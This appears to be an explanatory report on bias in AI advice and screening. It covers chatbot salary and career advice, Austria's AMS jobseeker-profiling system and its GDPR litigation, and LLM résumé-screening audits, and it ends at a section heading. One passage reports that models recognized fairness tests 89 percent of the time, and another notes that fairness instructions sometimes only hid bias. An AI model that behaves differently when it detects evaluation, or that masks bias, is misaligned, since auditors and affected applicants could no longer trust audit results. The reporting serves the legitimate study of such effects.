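Chatbots can advise men to seek higher pay than women. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) asked models to help job candidates prepare for a negotiation. In their first study, 6,000 open-ended requests stated the candidate's gender, and the recommended salary was $2,408 higher for men on average. In the second, 80,000 requests indicated gender only through a first name and pronouns. All four models (Llama 3.3, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6) recommended higher salaries for men, with gaps from $1,594 for Llama 3.3 to $15,915 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Llama 3.3 dates from 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 2026, so newer models are not necessarily fairer.

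The second study also asked the models to rank 25 things a candidate might negotiate over. They ranked remote work, parental leave and flexible hours higher for women, and stock options, relocation money and severance pay higher for men. Born and colleagues had 500 American adults rate how strongly each item suggested a caregiver or a breadwinner, and the gender differences in the models' rankings closely followed those ratings (a correlation of −0.71, where −1 would be a perfect match). No prompt mentioned children or said what the candidate wanted. Without that information, the models relied on gender, just as the models in the counselling audit relied on class when they lacked a pupil's grades.

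Born and colleagues argue that it is discrimination to apply an average to someone who has revealed nothing about what they want, even if more women than men want flexible hours and the ranking is therefore a reasonable first guess. They also cite research in which men's and women's preferences differ less once people see what flexible terms cost them in later pay. The guess is hard for the user to spot because each list looks sensible by itself and a woman never sees the list a man would have got, whereas an employer can compare the salaries it pays.

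A chatbot's assessment of someone could also make itself true through salary advice, because a person who asks for $15,000 less will often get less, and later raises are usually a percentage of the first salary. Born and colleagues cite decades of evidence that people's expectations before a negotiation affect its outcome, but they didn't study what users do with a chatbot's advice.

Details in a prompt other than gender can also change the salary a chatbot recommends. In *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* (2024), the median recommendation from the May 2024 version of GPT-4o differed by $23,000 depending on whether the new employee or the employer was asking. The models in that audit, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, are now old, but the result shows how much a question's framing can matter.

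### Who writes the thin question

The counselling audit suggests that students do worst when they give a chatbot a label but no academic record. That would worsen inequality if the students who know least about college also wrote the least informative questions, which seems plausible. A student whose parents went to university may know to mention course choices and test scores, while the first in a family to apply may just ask whether college is worth it for someone like them.

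No published study shows that poorer people write thinner prompts to chatbots, and the best evidence points the other way, if anything. Bassignana, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2025) collected 6,482 real prompts for *The AI Gap* from 1,000 people in Britain and the United States, who placed themselves on a ten-step social ladder. Prompts from the lowest steps averaged 27.0 words, against 22.3 in the middle and 18.4 at the top, and their language was slightly more concrete. Some of the extra words were greetings and thanks, so longer prompts don't necessarily contain more useful information. The prompts also covered all kinds of topics, not just education.

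Bassignana and colleagues found that a very simple program could guess a writer's class from the prompts somewhat better than chance. A large language model may well be able to do the same, so its answers could reflect a student's poverty even if the student never mentions it. The study also found that people on the lowest steps of the social ladder used chatbots less, especially for work and study. Going without advice may harm them more than biased advice would.

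The closest thing to a test of whether less informed people get worse answers from chatbots is a study of financial advice rather than education. Vereckey, in *AI financial advice is surprisingly good*, describes research by Taha Choukhmane of MIT and colleagues. They asked 1,000 adults to write their own questions about saving and investing, sent these to GPT-5.2, GPT-5.6 or Gemini 3 Flash, and simulated what would happen to someone who followed the advice for life. In the simulations, the answers given to less financially literate people led to about 4 percent less wealth at age 60. The answers given to people who had never used AI for financial advice led to about 6 percent less, a difference of nearly $100,000.

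Women's questions also led to about 4 percent less wealth than men's. Choukhmane and colleagues attributed about two thirds of that gap to the questions themselves. Women wrote more about family and groceries, and men about strategy and growth. The remaining third came from the label, because the models changed their advice when the researchers marked the same question as coming from a woman. So what people ask can matter more than what a model assumes about them, though asking about different things isn't the same as leaving out facts.

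The advice was also good overall, and it encouraged people to save more and invest more widely than they usually do. Someone who can't afford a financial adviser may gain from it even if a richer person gets a slightly better answer. The same could be true of college advice for a student whose school has no counsellor available.

If the problem is that students' questions contain too little detail about them, it is fairly easy to fix. A chatbot could ask for a student's grades, courses and interests before giving an opinion, and Adamczyk and colleagues recommend building educational systems this way. But they tested descriptions that already contained these facts, so it is not yet known whether a system that has to ask for them would give less biased advice.

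### Whether the advice changes what people do

No published study has followed students who got advice from a chatbot to see which colleges they applied to or which careers they chose. Nor has anyone tested whether giving groups different advice leads them to make different choices. Adamczyk and colleagues say that only a study of systems in use could show whether the biases they found do any harm.

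Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, had a representative sample of 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, and two to three weeks later about 76 percent of these people said they had followed its advice. Among those who had discussed careers, 65 percent said so. But so did 60 percent of a comparison group who had only chatted about hobbies, which suggests that people overstate how much they follow advice. When the model had the person's details, 78 percent said they had followed its advice, against 74 percent when it didn't. The details that make advice fairer may therefore also make it slightly more persuasive.

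Actual behaviour seems harder to change. For *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), researchers entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of it they would give to a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another person and some with nobody. Neither kind of advice changed how much they gave. A donation is a small decision about someone else's welfare, so this isn't strong evidence about careers, but it is a reason to distrust the 76 percent figure.

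In the trial closest to career counselling, talking to a chatbot widened the range of careers people explored. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2026) reports that people spent four days reflecting on their careers, either by talking to a GPT-4o chatbot or by answering nearly the same questions in a written survey. In the larger of its two studies, which 224 people completed, the chatbot group ended up less committed to their career plans and more doubtful than the survey group, and a month later they were exploring a broader range of careers. All of these differences were small. The people whom the chatbot had pressed hardest to decide were the most doubtful at the end, though perhaps it pressed them because they were already hesitating.

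Teenagers also report both effects. In EAB's survey, 18 percent said they had dropped a college from their list because of something AI told them. Education Week (2026) reports from the same survey that nearly half had discovered a school they didn't know about, and a third had become more interested in a particular college. In this survey, chatbots widened students' options more often than they narrowed them. But the averages don't show whether poorer students were more likely to drop colleges and richer students more likely to discover them, as the argument about entrenched inequality requires.

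A few trials have tested career advice itself. In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026), a coach built on Claude Sonnet helped people make more progress on career goals they had set for the coming month. Wang (2026), in *Experimental Study on the Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, registered an experiment on whether AI advice changes how 93 Chinese university students rank job offers. The registry lists no results, and the students played invented jobseekers. The experiment in which people gave up a free second interview after an AI had predicted their choice suggests that real decisions could shift too, but that situation was also imagined.

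If chatbots did discourage poorer students, the effect would reach later models slowly, through national statistics. The company that runs a chatbot doesn't learn whether a teenager the chatbot advised became a doctor. The teenager would only be counted as one more person from a poor family who didn't study medicine, and later models would learn from text that repeats those statistics. Nobody has measured how strong this feedback loop is. In Wisconsin, Perdomo and colleagues could check the colour labels against graduation records because the state held both. To do the same for chatbots, researchers would have to link the companies' conversation logs to records of college applications, with the students' consent.

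## Austria's system for sorting jobseekers

Austria's public employment service, the Arbeitsmarktservice (AMS), designed a system in which a very low score would reduce the help a jobseeker received, whereas a low score in the school and university cases was supposed to bring help. The software, the Labour Market Opportunities Assistance System (AMAS), estimated each jobseeker's chance of finding work and sorted people into three groups. The service began testing it in November 2018 and planned to require all its counsellors to use it from January 2021.

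### Groups A, B and C

*Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (Allhutter, Cech and colleagues, 2020) pieced together how the system worked from technical papers, policy documents and the service's answers to official inquiries. Group A was for people with more than a 66 percent chance of at least three months' work within the next seven months. Group C was for people with less than a 25 percent chance of at least six months' work within the next two years. Everyone else went into group B.

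The service planned to spend most of its training money on group B. It expected people in group A to find work without a course. It planned to offer people in group C less training and send them to an outside organisation for supervision. It said that, in its experience, expensive programmes did little for the job chances of people in groups A and C.

The company Synthesis built the forecasts from past jobseekers' records. It used logistic regression, a method that gives each fact about a person a weight, adds up the weights and converts the total into a percentage. The facts included gender, age, citizenship, education, health problems, type of occupation, the local job market and the person's recent employment record. In Synthesis's published example, being female had a weight of −0.14, which would lower a forecast of 68 percent for a man to 65 percent for a woman with an otherwise identical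 record. Care duties also lowered the forecast, but only for women. The service's president justified this by saying that caring had hardly affected men's job prospects in the data.

The weight for women can help or harm them. In this example it moves the woman from group A to group B, where she would get more help. But if the long-term forecast used the same weight, it would harm women near the lower cut-off. A man with a 27 percent chance would be in group B, while a woman with the same record would have a 24 percent chance and be in group C.

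The service defended its weights by saying the system captured the "harsh reality" of the labour market. That is a reasonable defence of a forecast. If employers are less likely to hire women with children, a model that leaves this out will overestimate their chances of finding work. But a lower forecast doesn't justify giving them less help. In an office that helped people with the worst prospects first, the same weight would move women up the queue.

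People under 25 kept full support whatever their group. The service also cited a policy of spending equally on women and men as a safeguard, but Allhutter and colleagues report that this policy had ended by the time they wrote. Refugees were especially likely to be in group C.

### How less help can make a forecast look better

Under Austria's plan, people assessed as having poor prospects would get less of the training that might have improved those prospects, so the plan itself could make the assessment self-fulfilling. In Wisconsin, by contrast, a red label could harm a pupil only if a school responded badly to it.

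The system would then have looked more accurate. Suppose the software puts 1,000 people in group C and 850 of them find no lasting work, so its prediction is correct for 85 percent of the group. Of the 150 who do find lasting work, 50 do so only because the service sent them on a course. If the service stops paying for the course, 900 people find no lasting work and the prediction is correct for 90 percent.

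These numbers are invented, but Synthesis did publish a similar measure. Between 81 and 91 percent of the people its models put in group C turned out to belong there, depending on the model and the type of jobseeker. Allhutter and colleagues quote Austria's Ombudsman Board, which examines complaints about public bodies, as arguing that if forecasts of poor prospects keep coming true, the service's help can't have done much for these people. Allhutter and colleagues add that the service would have had an awkward incentive, since every success with someone in group C would have made its software look less accurate.

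The system's design included the first two steps of the argument about entrenched inequality, a lower score for some groups and a rule for acting on it. It also included the fourth, because the service planned to keep updating the models with new data. The records included whether a person had already taken part in the service's programmes, so a decision about training could directly affect their next score.

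The third step, that the action lowers people's chances, is less certain. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, an account of a later court case, people in the lowest group would have kept access to 90 to 95 percent of support measures and lost only expensive specialist training. That is much milder than critics' description of people written off by the service. How much the loss would have lowered their chances depends on whether the specialist training was the part of the support that worked.

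### Poor prospects and the benefit of help

Johannes Kopf, a member of the service's board, argued that the system stopped the service from wasting resources on people who wouldn't benefit, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Austria’s employment agency rolls out discriminatory algorithm, sees no problem*. His argument treats a low chance of finding work as evidence that training won't help. Suppose one jobseeker has a 20 percent chance of work without a course and 35 percent with it, while another has 50 percent without it and 55 percent with it. The course raises the first person's chance by three times as much, but Austria's rule would give it to the second.

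The assumption could still be right for some people. Someone who is seriously ill may gain nothing from a welding course. But the software forecast only whether people would find work. To know who gains from a course, the service would need to compare similar people who did and didn't take it. Zezulka and Genin (2023), in *Performativity and Prospective Fairness*, point out that nobody had properly justified treating such forecasts as estimates of how well training works. Denise's adviser made the same assumption when giving the last tutoring place to the student with 60 percent.

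The employment service in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, uses a similar forecast in the opposite way. It predicts who is at risk of long-term unemployment, and its counsellors and managers use the scores to contact the people at highest risk first. If the help works, some of the forecasts will turn out to be wrong.

### The same score under two rules

To compare the two approaches, Zezulka and Genin built a small model of an employment office. Half the jobseekers are women, and 60 percent of the women and 20 percent of the men have care duties. One in five people of each gender is highly educated. Everyone's risk of long-term unemployment starts at 50 percent. Care duties raise it by 30 percentage points. A high level of education and a place on a training programme each lower it by 20.

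At first the office gives places at random to 40 percent of jobseekers, and 56 percent of women and 44 percent of men then become long-term unemployed. This 12-point gap comes entirely from care duties, because gender has no other effect in the model.

The office then trains software to predict each person's risk. Under the Flemish-style rule, it gives places to the 40 percent with the highest risk. Under the Austrian-style rule, it gives them to people in the middle of the risk range. There are more of these people than places, so each has a two-in-three chance of getting one. The table shows who gets a place.

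| Type of jobseeker | Share of women | Share of men | Risk without training | Places under the Flemish-style rule | Places under the Austrian-style rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care duties, less educated | 48% | 16% | 80% | Everyone | No women, two in three men |
| Care duties, highly educated | 12% | 4% | 60% | Everyone | Two in three |
| No care duties, less educated | 32% | 64% | 50% | Nobody | Two in three |
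| No care duties, highly educated | 8% | 16% | 30% | Nobody | Nobody |

With no training, 64 percent of women and 52 percent of men would become long-term unemployed. The Flemish-style rule trains the 60 percent of women who have care duties and 20 percent of the men. Training lowers the risk by 20 points among those who receive it, so the overall rate falls by 12 points to 52 percent for women and by 4 points to 48 percent for men. The gap shrinks from 12 points to 4.

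Under the Austrian-style rule, about 29 percent of women and 56 percent of men get training. The share is lower for women because nearly half of them have care duties and little education, and so get none. Long-term unemployment is then 58 percent among women and 41 percent among men, and the gap grows to 17 points.

Part of that growth is accidental. Men with care duties and little education can get a place, but women in the same position can't, because the software took gender into account and gave the men a slightly lower risk, just inside the cut-off. If the rule had shut out both groups, the gap would have been about 15 points. Strict cut-offs can produce accidents like this in real systems too.

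The two rules lead to almost the same total, with 50 percent of all jobseekers becoming long-term unemployed under the Flemish-style rule and 49 percent under the Austrian-style one. They mostly change who gets the places, because in the model a place helps everyone equally. The Austrian service denied this when it said that training did little for group C. The model therefore can't be used to refute the service's claim, but it does show how the rule would harm women if the service were wrong. It also covers only one round, because Zezulka and Genin assumed that today's decisions don't change who becomes unemployed later. It therefore can't show whether a gap would keep growing, since that depends on how each round affects the next.

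### The rules on Swiss records

Zezulka and Genin (2024), in *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions to the Fair Distribution*, simulated both rules using data on 64,296 people in German-speaking Switzerland who registered as unemployed in 2003. They used half of the records to build their models and the other half for the simulation. In the original data, 43.6 percent of women and 39.7 percent of men had no work for a year and so counted as long-term unemployed, a gap of 3.9 percentage points.

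The researchers first estimated how much each of six kinds of programme would help each person, by comparing people with similar records who had taken different programmes or none. Vocational, computer and language courses helped most, cutting the risk of long-term unemployment by 5 to 11 percentage points on average, while job-search and employment programmes raised it by 2 to 3. If the same was true in Austria, people who lost access to the most effective measures would have lost much of the benefit, even while keeping 90 to 95 percent of the measures.

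The researchers also predicted each person's risk, used it to place people in a queue, and filled the programmes in that order until no places were left. The Flemish-style queue ran from the highest risk to the lowest. The Austrian-style queue began with the middle 40 percent by risk, followed by everyone else in random order. In one version of the simulation, each person got the programme that had the greatest estimated benefit for them among those with places left. The table shows the gender gaps in that version.

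| Who comes first, and which risk score | Gap with programmes at their 2003 size | Gap with programmes five times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Highest risk, ordinary score | 3.2 points | 0.9 points |
| Middle risk, ordinary score | 3.4 points | 1.2 points |
| Highest risk, score corrected to be "fair" to women and men | 4.1 points | 3.0 points |

The Austrian-style rule was no more efficient than the other. Under both rules, 38.6 percent of people became long-term unemployed when the programmes were their real size, and 34.6 percent when they were larger. This undercuts the main argument for the Austrian-style rule, that money spent on the people with the worst prospects is wasted.

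The rule also did little damage in this simulation. The gap was 3.4 points, smaller than the real one in 2003 and only 0.2 points larger than under the Flemish-style rule. In the small model, the two rules differed by 13 points. One probable reason for the smaller difference here is that Switzerland's most effective programmes had few places, so the order of the queue affected few people. The Austrian plan used fixed cut-offs, and people below them would not simply have waited at the back of a queue. Nobody has run the simulation with Austria's own cut-offs and data.

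The corrected score in the last row comes from a standard fairness method, which requires the software to identify the same share of women as of men among people who do become long-term unemployed. The ordinary score identified a larger share of the women, and it also predicted long-term unemployment for women more often overall. Equalising the shares lowered women's scores, although their real risk was unchanged. Women therefore got fewer places in the effective programmes, and the gap ended up slightly larger than in the original data. Another common correction, which requires the software to predict long-term unemployment at the same rate for women and men, also made the gap larger than the ordinary score did. Corrections to university dropout scores carry the same risk for Hispanic students who need help.

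Choosing the right programme for each person helped more than either the order in which people were served or the corrections. Giving people the programme with the greatest estimated benefit, instead of a random one, cut the share who became long-term unemployed by about 1.5 percentage points, or by about 3.7 points if the programmes were five times larger. This also narrowed the gender gap. Risk still determined who went first, and estimated benefit determined only which programme each person got. Zezulka and Genin suggest that a later system might drop risk scores and look directly for the allocation with the best and fairest results.

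These estimates assume that the records contain everything that influenced both the counsellors' choices and the results. The researchers had unusually good data, including counsellors' opinions of their clients' prospects, but a counsellor may still have noticed something that nobody wrote down. The figures for larger programmes also assume that a course still works when five times as many people take it. It may not if it mainly puts one applicant ahead of another for the same job.

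### When advice counts as a decision

The legal dispute over the Austrian system was mostly about who made the decision rather than who got the training. In August 2020, Austria's data protection authority banned the system from January 2021 unless the employment service found a suitable legal basis. *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023), a judgment by Austria's Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof), sets out the authority's objections.

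One was that the software created new information about people without a law expressly allowing it. The other concerned Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. The article gives people the right not to face a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the person explicitly agrees.

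Under the service's guidelines, counsellors had the final say, which suggested that no decision was solely automated. The authority replied that these were internal instructions that nobody outside could check, and that some counsellors might simply adopt the score. In December 2020 the Federal Administrative Court, the first court to hear the case, sided with the service. It held that Article 22 covers only decisions made without any human involvement, and that whether busy counsellors would copy the score in practice was a separate question.

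On 7 December 2023 the European Union's Court of Justice made this position much harder to defend. It ruled that SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores for banks, makes a decision under Article 22 when it calculates a score that a bank's choice depends on heavily. In the case before the court, a low score led the bank to refuse a loan almost every time. The court rejected a narrower reading, under which SCHUFA only does preparatory work and the bank makes the decision. Under that reading, a customer might get no explanation from either company, because SCHUFA would have decided nothing and the bank wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

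The Verwaltungsgerichtshof had waited for this ruling, and two weeks later it annulled the 2020 judgment. It rejected the authority's objection about the legal basis, because Austrian law described the service's task and the data it could use clearly enough. The remaining issue was Article 22. Under the European court's test, a counsellor's formal right to the last word no longer settled it, and the answer depended on how much the counsellor relied on the score in practice. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025), a summary by the EU agency that studies working conditions, reports that the case then went back for a fresh review.

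On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court again ruled for the service. It found that the counsellors' part was "not merely formal, but rather substantive in nature". Counsellors always interviewed the jobseeker before making an assessment. They were trained to look for factors the software couldn't capture, such as motivation, debts and housing problems, and were free, or even obliged, to depart from its result. The software couldn't overwrite their corrections. Offices also monitored how often counsellors changed the software's results, so that they could step in if someone accepted every result without thinking.

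PPC Land reports that the court found no sign that, despite these rules, counsellors would let the software decide. The authority had cited expert reports that people tend to adopt a computer's recommendation, and experiments on hiring support that concern. But the employment caseworkers Liu and colleagues describe largely ignored their tool, so the tendency isn't universal. The best evidence would be how often Austrian counsellors changed a person's group in the pilot, and what happened to the people they moved.

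The legal defence also conflicted with the reason for buying the software. The ministry responsible expected it to save staff time and money. But the service's president told an equality watchdog that counsellors would explain the result to each client, along with any reasons for overruling it. That takes longer than advising someone without a score, so the system would save little time unless counsellors skipped these explanations. If they did skip them, the software would in effect be making the decisions. Allhutter and colleagues note that Austrian counsellors already had heavy workloads and short appointments.

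Human control might not have protected jobseekers with poor prospects. The service defended its software partly by saying that counsellors' own forecasts were gloomier. If so, a counsellor who overruled the software might well have moved someone to a lower group. Article 22 concerns how a decision is made and whether the person can challenge it, but a careful human decision to withhold training could lower someone's chances just as much as an automatic one.

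### A victory after the system had gone

The ruling came too late to save the project. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the ban had also covered storing and processing the data, so the service deleted everything connected with the system in autumn 2020 and lost work worth about €2.5 million. Kopf said the ruling proved the service had acted legally and complained about "public prejudgments", but added that the service would not revive the project. Eurofound describes the ruling as supporting the system's continued use, although the service had already deleted it.

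Nobody measured what the system did to jobseekers. The pilot was shorter than the two-year forecast that put people in group C. Because the scores were deleted, researchers can't compare people just above and below the 25 percent line, as Perdomo and colleagues did with the red and yellow labels in Wisconsin. The evidence against the Austrian design therefore comes from its rules, an invented population and Swiss records from 2003. This evidence is a good reason to distrust the rule, but it doesn't show that anyone in Austria lost a job because of it. Zezulka and Genin recommend that services build some random assignment into such systems from the start so that they can measure the effects.

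Zezulka and Genin wrote in 2024 that employment services in Australia, the Netherlands, Flanders and elsewhere were still using forecasts of jobseekers' unemployment. Flanders still used its scores only to decide whom to contact first. In Switzerland, counsellors continued to choose programmes themselves, although a pilot in the canton of Fribourg from 2012 to 2014 had given counsellors estimates of how long each person would be out of work.

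Kopf told the Austrian press that anyone starting again today would probably use AI instead of regression. He said the service was still doing its own research and exchanging ideas with other European employment services. An AI model might well forecast unemployment more accurately, but the forecast wouldn't show which jobseekers would benefit from a course.

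## Résumé screening by language models

Applicants who get a low score from an employer's screening software usually lose the chance of an interview and get no help, whereas jobseekers with a low score from Austria's software would have lost some training. Employers increasingly use large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, to do this first screening. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) cites surveys in which 62 percent of British companies use AI for hiring.

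Most research on these models asks whether they treat applicants differently because of their names. The answer has changed within about three years.

### Matched résumés and human employers

Adamczyk and colleagues audited chatbot counsellors with matched profiles, a method first used to test human employers. Researchers send employers job applications that usually differ only in the applicant's name, and count the replies.

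The economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published the best-known experiment in 2004. Résumés with names such as Emily and Greg got 50 percent more callbacks from employers in Boston and Chicago than résumés with names such as Lakisha and Jamal (about 9.7 percent compared with 6.5 percent). A better résumé raised the callback rate much more for applicants with White-sounding names than for those with Black-sounding names.

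Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters repeated the test in 2022 with about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest American companies. Distinctively Black names lowered the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points, or 1.6 points after allowing for employer and type of job. Some companies discriminated far more than others. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) also cites a review of more than 140 such studies in 30 countries, which found widespread discrimination that had changed little over time. A model therefore doesn't have to be perfect to treat applicants more equally than the people it replaces.

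### A bias that changed direction

In 2024 Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington found that models favored White-associated names in 85 percent of comparisons, with Black men at the greatest disadvantage, as Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) report in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*. Wilson and Caliskan tested three embedding models, which turn a text into a long list of numbers and don't answer questions. They ranked the résumés by how closely their numbers matched those of the job description. The 85 percent figure measures how often White-associated names ranked higher, not by how much. It is still widely quoted, but the software tested is older than today's chatbots and works differently.

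In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) copied the design of the 2022 experiment but replaced the employers with 14 language models. They took 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and wrote four pairs of candidates for each, which made 24,024 pairs per model. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but only one had a distinctively Black name. The model answered "yes" or "no" when asked whether to offer a phone interview. In the gender test, 13 of the models judged 48,048 pairs each.

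The table shows five of the models. A positive number means a higher rate of yes answers for White or male names, and a negative number means a higher rate for Black or female names.

| Model | White minus Black (points) | Male minus female (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
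| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured White names by slightly more than human employers did in 2022. Every later model either showed no reliable gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points (Llama 3.1 8B). GPT-3.5-turbo was also the only model that favoured men. Ten of the other twelve favoured women, by up to 5.80 points (Claude 3 Haiku).

The evidence for the change of direction depends on a single old model, though the 2024 embedding results make the change more believable. Gao and colleagues think the companies' later training first pushed models past neutrality and then brought some of them, such as GPT-5.4-mini, back towards it. That fits the overcorrection Adamczyk and colleagues suspected in school counselling, but neither study tested this explanation. Gao and colleagues also point out that a screener which favours Black or female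 names still fails the test of equal treatment.

A preference for one name would matter less if models reliably chose the better candidate. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, made pairs of résumés in which one candidate had all the other's qualifications plus some extra ones that the job asked for. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better candidate 96 percent of the time, and smaller and older models generally did worse. When the two candidates were equally qualified, the models could choose neither, but often picked one anyway. For some occupations, such as software engineering, some models picked Black and female candidates more often.

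### Pay, dialect and disability

Keita and colleagues found a bias against women in a different task, estimating salaries. They took 2,484 anonymous résumés and made twelve versions of each, one for every combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. Five models estimated a salary for every version, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. The male versions got higher estimates on average in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98 to 2.82 percent. The models were mostly old or small, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, so this doesn't contradict the finding that bias has changed in newer models.

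The male and female versions also described the candidates differently. In one example, the same administrator was Mrs. Emily Walker, an "understanding" professional and "people manager", and then Mr. Ryan Allen, a "technical" professional and "technical lead". To separate the effect of the wording from that of the name, title and pronouns, Keita and colleagues swapped the descriptions in 300 of the résumés, so that some men had the wording written for women and the reverse. The wording written for men raised the salary estimate in all eight combinations they tested, by 1.0 to 2.9 percent. The male name, title and pronouns raised it reliably in only four, where they accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap. Much of the apparent gender gap therefore came from the way people tend to describe men. This still disadvantages women, whose references often use the warmer words, and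 deleting names from résumés wouldn't solve it.

Subtler signs of identity can matter more than names. Keita and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which adding disability-related awards to a résumé lowered the rank that GPT-4 gave it, and another from the same year in which models suggested less prestigious jobs for people whose text was in African American English. Instructing models to be fair reduced the bias against disability, but in the dialect study it only hid the bias. More generally, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, found that models that passed direct tests for prejudice still made stereotyped associations. Name audits may therefore make current models look fairer than they are, because names are the sign of identity that companies are most likely to have checked.

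In a 2025 study by Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks, simple instructions against discrimination stopped working once the prompt contained realistic context. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates, four times the largest race gap in Gao and colleagues' audit.

### Why audits disagree

The most careful recent audit, *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026), found almost no evidence that models treat applicants differently because of their names. Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, using applications that differed only in the name. Each model rated the applications one at a time, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked them in groups of four. Vohra and Ravikiran chose their main test and 36 comparisons in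 advance. None of the 36 was significant after a correction for the number of tests, which is needed because a few would look significant by luck.

The study also tested whether its method could detect bias by adding artificial gaps to some rankings. The method detected the larger gaps but did not reliably detect ones as small as those in dispute. For hiring, the data rule out a ranking penalty for Black names of more than about a twentieth of a place in a list of four. Black names had a small advantage in the ratings, 0.05 of a point on a five-point scale, which fell just short of statistical significance. The study used only twelve invented profiles in each field and switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning where it could.

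Audits disagree partly because they ask models different questions. A model can rate two people equally but estimate different salaries for them, or rank one above the other when they appear side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran found that being listed first raised a candidate's rank by about a tenth of a place, at least as much as any group gained from its names. An audit that always listed White names first would have mistaken this effect of order for racial bias.

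The models also often recognized that they were being tested. When four identical applications carried names of different races, the models ranked them as ties every time and described the request as a test of fairness or bias 89 percent of the time. When the applications varied in quality, which made the comparison less obvious, the models described it that way only 2 percent of the time. Vohra and Ravikiran based their ranking results on the applications of varying quality, which are more like those an employer receives.

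Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, cite a test in which a clinical AI agent changed its answer in 8.7 percent of cases when researchers repeated the same request. Auditors who don't measure this instability first can mistake it for discrimination. The paper also describes an experiment with 14.8 million prompts in which conclusions about the size and even the direction of the bias depended on how the prompts signaled a person's group, such as by name or by stated identity.

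Unstable rankings are a problem for individual applicants even if the effects even out across groups. *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (2026) tested search models that pick candidates from a pool. The researchers gave everyone in a pool the same name, then replaced it with another in every profile. In pools of 50, this changed who came first 45.5 percent of the time. No group gained, but an applicant could lose first place for no reason connected with the job.

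Finally, audits go out of date. According to *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), someone who sees only a model's answers can't tell whether the provider has changed how it runs the model or replaced it with another under the same name. An employer that relies on last year's audit may be using software that the audit didn't cover.

### Recruiters who follow a biased recommendation

Employers often answer worries about bias by pointing out that a human makes the decision. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested how well this protects applicants. They analysed the choices of 528 people in the United States, recruited online to screen applicants for 16 jobs, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. In each scenario, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two of the applicants were White men, two were equally qualified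 Black, Asian or Hispanic men, and the fifth lacked the qualifications. Participants who rejected the unqualified applicant therefore had to choose more people from one racial group than the other.

Participants first chose without help and then with recommendations they believed came from an AI. In fact the researchers had set the recommendations. Some were neutral, some were moderately biased at levels the researchers had measured in real embedding models, and some were completely one-sided. The table gives the results for the eight well-paid jobs.

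| Recommendations | How often the recommendations favoured White candidates | How often participants favoured White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately favoured White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Always favoured White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately favoured the other group | 26% | 25% |
| Always favoured the other group | 0% | 9% |

Without AI, or with neutral AI, participants chose candidates from the two groups about equally often. With biased recommendations, they copied the bias almost exactly, resisting slightly only when the bias was total. In some conditions, even participants who called the recommendations poor changed their choices a lot. Hiring experience made no clear difference, though few participants had much. Taking a test of unconscious bias beforehand seemed to make people choose against stereotype about 13 percent more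 often, but none of the individual comparisons behind this was statistically significant.

The experiment probably overstates how easily professionals follow AI recommendations. The four qualified applicants were equally good, so following the recommendation never meant choosing a weaker one, and a recruiter might well overrule software that rejected an obviously stronger person. Participants also weren't very attentive. In 15 percent of the original trials they chose the unqualified applicant, whom the AI never recommended, and Wilson and colleagues discarded these trials. But a shortlist often includes several people who could all do the job, and a small bias in the software can then decide who gets the interview.

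Human review alone therefore offers little protection against a biased recommendation. Austria's counsellors at least interviewed each jobseeker, but a recruiter with hundreds of applications has little besides the résumé to check the software's recommendation against. Many recruiters also look only at the applicants the software ranks near the top, so they can reject some of those applicants but can't reconsider anyone ranked lower.

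The experiment also showed that people copied a bias in favour of minority applicants as readily as one against them. If a current model slightly favours Black names, human reviewers will probably copy that preference too.

### If current models don't penalise minority names

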